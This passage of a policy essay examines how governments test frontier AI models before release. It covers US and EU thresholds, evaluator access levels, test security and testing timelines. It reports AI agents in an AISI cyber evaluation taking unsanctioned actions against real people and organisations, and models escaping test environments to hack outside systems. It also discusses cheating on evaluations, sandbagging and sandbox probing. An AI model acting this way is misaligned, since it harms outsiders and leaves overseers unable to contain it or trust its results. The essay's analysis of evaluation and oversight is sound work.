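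The European Union relies much more on a published threshold. Its AI Act has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which a developer can estimate before training begins. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

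The category has a different purpose from the American one. A developer whose model falls into it has a continuing duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but no government test is required before each release. The Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation, for instance to investigate a suspected systemic risk.

### What each body tests for

The four arrangements cover different dangers:

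- Executive Order 14409 covers advanced cyber capabilities and nothing else.
- AISI tests cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The AI Security Institute also names criminal misuse as a priority.
- CAISI's founding announcement in 2025 named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also tests safeguards, and in autumn 2026 it published guidance with the NSA and CISA on AI agents that act without instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, which reports the guidance, gives the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
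- The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A heading such as "cyber" gives little information about the test itself. The AI Security Institute begins with what it calls risk modelling. It traces a path from something a model can do, such as writing code, to a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and then looks for tests that measure steps along the path. Many of its cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. A program can score the result, since the model either finds the text or doesn't.

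Other risks need less structured tests. Experts may take the model through the known steps of a crime, or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets.

These differences help to explain why the American order starts with cyber. Mythos had just shown that the danger was real, the scoring is relatively clear, and the NSA knows a lot about hacking. Leading models also tend to be strong in several fields, so a cyber threshold would probably also cover many of the models that worry biologists. But the order's benchmark still measures only those models' hacking ability, so it would not have revealed the biological weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5.

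A specialised model could go untested. A model trained for biological research but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, whatever it could do with a pathogen. CAISI might still test it, but only if the developer had a separate agreement. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that narrow criteria could leave such gaps, as could a major developer's refusal to take part.

The threshold also doesn't account for safeguards. Two models with the same hacking ability would qualify equally, even if one reliably refused to help criminals and the other helped them after a few attempts. This is defensible for deciding which models to examine more closely, since safeguards can fail and a stolen model can be used without them. The threshold is much less useful for deciding how widely a developer can safely release a model.

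Loss of control is perhaps the most serious omission. It means an AI system acting outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot readily correct. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped secure test environments and hacked outside organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that, during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A hacking benchmark measures whether a model could do such things if someone told it to, but not whether it would do them without being told, which is the problem these incidents raised.

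### Planning around a secret threshold

A classified threshold makes it hard for a developer to know months ahead whether its next model will qualify. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said that how to decide which systems qualify was one of the main questions the order left open. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to prepare for the classified benchmarking and consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period.

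That advice nearly solves the problem for the largest developers. OpenAI can assume that its best new model will qualify for testing and plan accordingly. Companies just behind the leaders can't be sure, so they might reserve a month for a test that never happens, or promise customers a launch date and miss it because of a test they didn't expect. They can ask the government early, but a model still in training keeps changing, so an answer given in March may be wrong by May.

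Publishing a threshold would again give the security officials reason to worry that developers will aim just below it. A developer might hold back a little hacking ability until after launch, or train the model to do badly on the benchmark's tasks while remaining capable of similar ones.

This is a good reason to hide the tasks but a weaker reason to hide the threshold. Officials could announce, for example, that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the test networks secret. A developer would then know roughly where it stood, and could stay below the threshold only by making its model less capable, which would hardly count as evading the test. NIST already runs a testbed that scores models on data it keeps secret, according to ExecutiveGov. An adversary might learn something about the NSA's concerns even from a general description,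 though probably less than from developers' published accounts of their models' hacking abilities.

The European approach deals with gaming differently. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is public, so a developer could stop training just short of it, but the Commission can also designate models below it. This makes staying under the threshold an unreliable way to avoid the category, but it also leaves developers less certain about whether their models will be included.

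Cairncross objected to any fixed rules, telling a security conference in August that the framework needed a "flexible" structure and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process, according to The Straits Times. He was exaggerating, but models do improve faster than agencies usually write rules. The agencies could still publish a threshold and revise it every few months, giving developers notice.

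### Whether one agency should set and apply the standard

Letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide who has crossed it has practical advantages. People who know how real attacks work can judge both, decisions come faster, and fewer people handle the secrets. The director must also consult other officials, although all of them work for the same administration.

But the NSA's testers could underestimate a model without any outsider noticing. The agency also has an interest in a low threshold, which would give it an early look at more models that could help its own hacking.

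The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for outside checks in October 2026, under which the Defense Department would choose the research centres. The federation suggested MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud computing services for federal use. Under FedRAMP, assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorise it.

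The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions those partners perform. A hospital network or bank now cannot tell whether it is eligible for early access to a covered model, or why officials chose a competitor.

The research centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA would be contradicting its own customer. It would help if the centres' reports also went to someone outside the department, such as the national cyber director or the congressional intelligence committees.

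Outside assessors would be most useful for checking measurements. A second team could run the same model with different tools to find out whether the NSA had underestimated it. But how much hacking ability is too much depends on how well defended the country's networks are and how much delay is worth accepting. A laboratory's technical staff have no special authority to settle that question.

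## What the developer provides and how the tests are secured

A government evaluator's results depend on what the developer lets the evaluator's staff do with the model. Since the summer of 2026, both sides have also had to think harder about what the model is allowed to do during testing, because AI agents under test at AISI took action against real people on the internet.

### What each kind of access reveals

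The simplest arrangement is ordinary access through an API, an interface that lets the tester's software send prompts to the model and collect its answers. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester sees roughly what a customer would see. That is enough to find obvious faults and to check whether the safeguards stop a casual attempt at misuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the alternatives, points out that customer services also limit how many requests a user can send, so a tester may be unable to repeat a task often enough to get a reliable figure. In the summer of 2026 AISI reported that AI agents' measured capability changed when it raised the cap on the computing power they could use, so the tester's computing allowance can affect the results too.

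A developer can reduce safeguards by supplying a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, or by switching off the classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI warned that the results did not describe the models as the public gets them, but they do show OpenAI how much now depends on its safeguards.

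Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If testers can read this raw reasoning, they can often tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, misread the task or decided not to help. They may also notice cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. The written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is useful evidence but not proof.

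The developer can also provide the probabilities behind each answer. A language model builds text from small pieces called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but could spot it without asking repeatedly if the probabilities were available.

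Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model further on their own examples. This can remove refusals or reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It is especially relevant when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, because testers can then try what a malicious customer might do.

The deepest access covers the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. Testers can use these to look for hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off, or for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They don't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run this kind of analysis for them on its own servers or invite them on site. A copy would let testers work independently, but losing it would do the most damage.

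Most of the evidence that this deepest level of access is useful comes from open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January 2026. Its value for the leading closed models is therefore a reasonable extrapolation.

### Why a refusal gives no estimate of capability

If a tester puts 100 questions about a dangerous area of biology to a model through the ordinary API and the model refuses all of them, it scores zero. But the model might know none of the answers or all of them, so its true score could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

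Now suppose the model refuses 90 questions and answers ten, six of them correctly. Its true score could be anywhere from 6, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to 96, if it would have got them all right. The tester can't assume that it would also have got 60% of the refused questions right, because it presumably refused the questions that looked most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

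The developer then supplies a helpful-only version and switches off the classifiers. This version answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right. The tester now has a usable figure, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a figure a lower bound, because better prompts or extra tools might raise it. The helpful-only version is also a slightly different model, and its different training may have made it a little better or worse at biology.

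The original 100 refusals are still evidence that the safeguards work, at least against someone who asks only once. A more determined person may get past them, as AISI's red team has shown. According to a *New York Times* article republished by The Indian Express, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If the safeguards in the example fail, the developer should worry about a model that scores 70.

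### What the developer can tell the testers

Testers also work better when they have the developer's own test results, which they can use to decide where to look and to check whether their own figures are plausible. In the most limited form of sharing, the developer confirms only that nothing it found contradicts the outside findings. OpenAI gave such an assurance to METR, a non-profit evaluator, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had to take it on trust. Full reports and transcripts are much more useful, because testers can see whether a low score reflects a real limit or a weak test. Some developers report results only with the safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

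Testers and the developer may do better to exchange results in stages. Testers who read the developer's report first may look for problems in the same places and miss the same ones. They could test the model alone first, then compare findings with the developer while there is still time to follow up any differences.

Information about training data helps testers interpret a poor score. A low score in virology is easier to believe if the developer left most virology papers out of the training data. If it included them, the testers should probably try harder to elicit better answers before accepting the score. Developers guard this information closely, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than a basic description.

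Companies have shared more about their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of the design, known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers produced. An ordinary attacker would not have this information but may have months to find a weakness by trial and error. A tester with only a few days can use the information to make up some of the difference. In July 2026 AISI also described testing the monitors that AI companies use internally, which an outsider with only customer access could not have reached.

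### Three levels of access and what they cost

The EU's code of practice says that developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It mentions best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods as three standards, but doesn't say what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard. For all three, they assume at least 20 working days of testing, which the code considers suitable for most evaluations.

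| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 ("state of the art") | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings and classifier responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | A large jump in capability |
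| AL3 ("more innovative") | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct testing of the classifiers | AL2 plus full internal reports, details of the training data and the data used to train safeguards | A release decision that depends on the result |

Even AL1 provides much more than a customer gets, since it includes a version without refusals. Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the code's wording using their own interpretation, based on what companies had made public, and they expect it to need updating. A developer could read "appropriate" more narrowly.

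Deeper access creates risks and extra work for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and access to its internals may let someone reconstruct parts of it. A helpful-only model would be just as useful to a criminal who got hold of a tester's login. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. The developer also has to find staff to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the weeks when it is busiest with the launch.

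Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods common in other industries. The model can stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically and give each tester only the access the job requires, while the system records who did what. Testers can read sensitive documents in a supervised room, and one named employee can handle all their requests. The researchers therefore think the leading companies could achieve AL2 now.

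They are probably right about AL2, but one of their arguments is weak. They suggest that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, but volunteering for a shallow test does not show that a company would gain from a deep one. The comparison with other industries also has limits, because a thief who steals a tester's password may get a model that will help with a cyber-attack, rather than the confidential accounts that an auditor's password may give.

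The parties can accept less of some of these items in exchange for more of others. If the schedule is tight, token probabilities can save time because testers don't have to repeat questions as often. But a thousand pages of documents won't help a tester who has three days to read them, and full details of the training data are a poor substitute for internal access when the concern is a hidden trigger.

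### What the evaluator owes in return

Most of these risks depend on how carefully outsiders handle their access. A report by RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, matches kinds of access to the threats they create. Its central finding, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, is that access varies widely between countries and companies, and that the field has no common framework for granting or withdrawing it, or for managing logins. Some of the biggest risks are familiar to any IT department. Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, a Croatian account of the report, lists stolen or carelessly handled credentials, failure to cancel access and users with more privileges than they need.

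The security terms can therefore be fairly ordinary. They can name the people who may use the model, set an end date for their access and require the evaluator to report a lost login at once. At CAISI the list of names may be long, because evaluators from across government can take part in its tests, so a developer should ask which other agencies will have logins.

A confidentiality agreement between two organisations is not enough to protect intellectual property. AISI tests models from direct competitors and recruits some staff from technology companies, where they may later work again. A developer can reasonably ask that each tester be personally bound to confidentiality, even after leaving the evaluator, and that the evaluator use what it learns only for evaluation. But the evaluator needs to be free to apply general lessons about testing to other models, or it would have to start afresh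 with each one.

CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but testers can't send classified questions to an ordinary company server. The developer must either run the model on computers approved for classified material or place a copy in a government facility, which means letting the weights leave its premises. Staff on both sides who see the questions need security clearance. If a test breaks down and none of the developer's cleared engineers is available, the testers may have to fix it alone.

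Evaluators have good reason to keep test questions from developers even when the material is not secret. A model trained on the questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure, and this can happen by accident if the questions circulate widely. The data company Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with CAISI under its new name. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that it was important to use questions the models had never seen.

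A developer needs enough information to challenge a bad result. In particular, it needs to know the standards being applied, more than the test questions themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards CAISI would apply under its new agreements. Before testing, the evaluator could share its method, scoring rules and a few sample questions. Afterwards, it could hand over the transcripts in which a fault appeared and retire the questions they contain from future tests.

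Secrecy is hard to maintain, however, when the model runs on the developer's machines, since every question passes through them. AISI asks developers not to log its queries, but it has to take their word that they comply. The model may also reveal who the evaluator is. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an open-source AI agent in one of its sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a staff member's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI warned that agents could pass such sensitive information to outside services. An agent that detects it is being tested may also behave differently, which makes the result less reliable.

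### Access by right in the European Union

All the British access described so far depends on the developer's continuing consent. In late September 2026, ITPro reported that AISI would not get new OpenAI and Anthropic models to test. In October, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirming that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Private evaluators are in a similar position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described their relationship with the companies they assess as lopsided.

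The European Commission has had enforceable powers over general-purpose models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then demand access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but the wording looks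 broad enough to cover access to a model's internals if the Commission can show that it needs that access.

The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. Before it demands access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Another article requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code.

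The Act omits much of the practical detail, but Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it selects the experts. A developer will want those rules to cover the same points as a voluntary agreement, such as who holds the logins and where the tests run, because the general duty of confidentiality doesn't settle them.

The European power is stronger than AISI's position but is used less often, and a developer could release a model that the AI Office has never tested. AISI usually sees models earlier and has working relationships with the engineers. At the end of August, CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that EU regulators were in talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those talks probably go differently because the regulators can compel a developer to hand over its model.

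### The AISI incident

Developers who give testers a model with fewer safeguards are assuming that the testers can contain it. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation consisted of 122 runs, in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert human.

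Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are not estimates of how the models behave for customers, because AISI had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers and opened the internet connection. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the actions, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

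None of the agents had to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. It acknowledged that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation itself. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

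AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised, with help from the NCSC: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI said it could now resume most of its evaluations, although this was only the first phase.

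Anthropic also suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after finding that its models had reached real systems from a badly configured outside test environment, according to CNA. So a developer may now withhold a model because it doubts the evaluator's security, even if it doesn't object to the test.

### What the two sides now have to settle

The evaluator can no longer treat internet access as a technical detail to decide alone. AISI now requires its staff to justify access for each test. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses outside testers' requests for access, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. Cutting the connection entirely would make tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers are online, and evaluators might underestimate a model as a result. For many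 tests, the evaluator could store the necessary tools locally or allow connections only to a short list of sites.

Someone also has to check that the test environment matches the agreement, because the set-up can be wrong even when the written scope is clear. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an outside evaluation in which an OpenAI model was told it had no internet access when it did. The made-up name of its target happened to match a real website, which the model attacked.

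Monitoring is harder to agree on because it conflicts with the evaluator's secrecy. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If Anthropic ran this during a government test, it would have to inspect the traffic that AISI wants nobody to log. The classifier might also mistake a legitimate attack on a simulated network for a real one and block it, which would lower the model's score. The evaluator could instead run the monitor itself and tell the developer only when the monitor raises an alarm.

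The agreement should also specify who can halt a test and when. Contact with a real outside system and an unexpected internet connection are both obvious reasons to stop. Either side should be able to stop the test immediately, without first proving fault. It would help to pause the access window during a halt, because otherwise an evaluator with four days left has a reason to hope that an odd signal is nothing.

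Some problems come to light only months after a test. The SC Media commentary argues that the customer in a testing contract should have a right to find out whether a fault discovered later affected its runs. Anthropic's review, which found three cases in more than 141,000 runs, shows why records matter. But developers and evaluators both like to delete sensitive material quickly. They could agree that the evaluator will keep sealed logs for a fixed period and open them only to investigate an incident.

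Liability is the least developed of these terms. In AISI's case, the evaluator opened the connection and made mistakes in the instructions, while the developers supplied the models and let the evaluator turn off the classifiers. If an outsider had suffered a loss, each side could have blamed the other. An agreement can't take away an outsider's right to sue, but it can set out who warns the people affected, who pays for the clean-up and how the two sides share any damages. The evaluator should normally be responsible for the test environment, which it controls. The developer should be responsible for dangerous behaviour that it had seen in its own tests and failed to mention, which would also give it a reason to share those results before the testing starts.

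## How long testing takes and when it happens

An evaluator may learn little about a model in three days, even with excellent access. AISI had three working days to test a major Anthropic model in early 2026, whereas a laboratory study of how much AI helps novices can take a summer. Developers and evaluators therefore have to agree which tests can be completed before launch, and whether to start them before the model is finished.

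### Where the time goes

Testers usually spend the first days preparing. They need working logins, and they have to adapt their tests to the new model and debug their own software. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who follow it to give testers enough time to design or adapt the tests and debug them, as well as to run them and analyse the results.

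A test may not happen if preparing it takes too long. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a private evaluator, a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it wanted would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, includes this episode in a list of published access periods. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the individual figures need some caution.

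Automated tests are fairly quick, but expert attacks on a model vary much more in length. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so an outside body can't expect the same treatment.

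Testers analyse results while they test, but the analysis still delays their findings until shortly before launch. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on those results.

The last stage is repair, followed by a check that the repair worked. None of the timelines that miclchen collected includes a duration for this stage. A developer can presumably adjust a filter much faster than it can retrain a model, and it would also have to repeat many of its own tests after retraining. If an agreement schedules only the testing days, the developer has to make repairs in whatever time is left.

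At the pace AISI described in 2024, an evaluator with 30 days would spend one to two weeks on automated tests and then another one to two weeks on manual work. The evaluator would finish between day 14 and day 28, leaving the developer 2 to 16 days for repairs. If the model also needs full expert red-teaming, which takes several weeks, the testing probably won't fit into 30 days unless the stages overlap.

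### A trial that takes longer than any window

Human uplift studies are the slowest tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes a laboratory trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people into a group of 77 who could use language models and a group of 76 who had only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

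The trial had 39 sessions. Even at one session every working day, they would take nearly eight weeks, and a 30-day window contains at most 22 working days. The researchers also had to recruit everyone beforehand and analyse the results afterwards. Their paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. An evaluator could tell a developer the main result privately much sooner, but the sessions alone would still take longer than 30 days.

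Making the trial smaller wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices who could complete a task, from 10% using the internet to 20% using AI. That would be worrying, but a trial with 77 people in each group would miss the difference more often than not at the usual 5% significance level, and it would be hard to learn anything from a trial with 20 in each group.

Participants also drop out and break the rules. In this trial, 25 stopped early or missed too many sessions, so Hong and colleagues analysed the results both with and without them. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools to study. Leaving them out didn't change any conclusions, but the researchers could check this only because they had surveyed participants at the end.

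By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial had therefore measured how much help an earlier generation of models could give, as the paper's title indicates.

An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by running the trial on a model already on sale, then using quick tests to estimate how much more the new one would help. This assumes that better scores on quick tests mean more help in a real laboratory, which is what such trials are meant to test. The approach is still better than a rushed trial. A developer that wants a human study of the new model itself has to hand over a checkpoint months before launch or accept that the results will arrive after it.

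### How long evaluators have had

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Outside testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, although OpenAI didn't say how long each person had access. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models before release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing.

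Later system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model, and evaluators' own reports give more precise periods. These come from miclchen's list, which ends in April 2026:

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work |
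| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | AISI | access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | CAISI | one week |
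| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests biological risks | 8 days |

The access periods OpenAI gave outside evaluators did not shrink steadily. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5 six months later. This doesn't settle whether the *Financial Times* was right, because the list leaves out OpenAI's own testers and all outside evaluators with unpublished access periods.

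The government evaluators, AISI and CAISI, had at most about a week with each of these Anthropic models. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". By AISI's 2024 estimates, a week is enough for automated tests and perhaps a little manual work. AISI may have had longer with other models, but many developers have never disclosed how much time they allowed.

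The access period can also be longer than the time available for testing. An evaluator that receives a login seven days before launch may lose one day to a failed login and another because its findings are due before launch. A safety halt, like AISI's pause after its July 2026 incident, uses up days too. The agreement could count testing time from the day the evaluator completes its first successful run, and set a separate date for the findings.

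### How 90 days became 30

The length of the American early-access window resulted from a political argument about delay. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the full text of the draft that President Trump refused to sign in May 2026. The draft's early-access clause matches the one in the signed order except for the number of days, which fell from 90 to 30.

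Some accounts made the draft sound stricter than it was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the 90 days "mandated", but developers would have taken part voluntarily, and the leaked text already contained the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks secured both the shorter window and the voluntary framework while others pushed for a compulsory one. If the leaked draft is a fair guide, he got the window shortened and kept the framework voluntary, as it already was in the draft.

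National security officials had wanted the 90 days, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, feared AI-led cyber-attacks could severely disrupt American banks. Steve Bannon, a longtime supporter of the president, and more than 60 other conservative leaders also wrote to the president urging him to sign. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft too (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the industry was not united behind the 14 days that some companies had asked for.

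The *Washington Post* reported that last-minute calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk called this false, and he and Meta said that the president had spoken to Musk and Zuckerberg only after the decision, according to Gulf News.

Bessent, Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then revived the order with the shorter window, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The 30-day figure looks like a compromise between 14 and 90 days, and none of these accounts connects it with how long a test takes.

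The case for 90 days is stronger if the window is also meant for fixing other people's software. Government testers might need two weeks to find out that a model can break into a common banking system, and the banks might then need months to install a fix. But the government doesn't need exclusive access to the model for all of that time, because trusted partners can continue the work once they receive it. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before its public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the partners another 60, defenders would still have 90 days in total.

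### What the 30 days run to

The window ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text in the Federal Register. Many reports mistakenly gave public release as the end point, including those in The Record and WIRED and a client briefing by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

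Whether the 30 days run to partner release or public release can make a large difference. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government's window could open on 30 January, 61 days before public release. If the 30 days ran to public release, the window would open on 2 March, a day after the partners received the model, and the government would not get the time alone with it that the arrangement was meant to provide.

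The end point is still vague. Latham & Watkins noted that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". If a developer had already given an early version to a few large customers or a private testing firm, it could argue about whether they counted. The order also doesn't cover developers that have no partner stage and release a model to everyone at once. The public launch is then presumably the end point, but the developer would be wise to get this in writing.

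The signed order sets a maximum number of days but no minimum, so a developer that offers five days is within its terms, though officials could ask for more. The May draft also set a maximum, according to the text that Gizmodo published, which has "up to" 90 days. SiliconANGLE had described the draft as asking for "at least" 90.

The unpublished framework that the administration finished in August kept the 30 days, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The sources also described high-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access to the models during the review. If those limits apply to the developer's own engineers, they could slow the launch preparations that Sacks expected to continue during the government's tests.

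Later announcements have not added a minimum time for government testing. On 3 December 2026, White House officials met six companies that had signed a separate accord on AI controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

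### The European figure of 20 business days

The European code comes closest to setting a minimum. It states that testers should get enough time for the particular risk and method, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that is appropriate in most cases. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, two days less than the American maximum.

The two figures cover different work. The European period is for designing, debugging, running and analysing tests, so repairs would take extra time. The American period covers whatever the government chooses to do with the model before the partners get it. The code also allows for differences between tests, since a familiar set of questions needs less time than an untried method.

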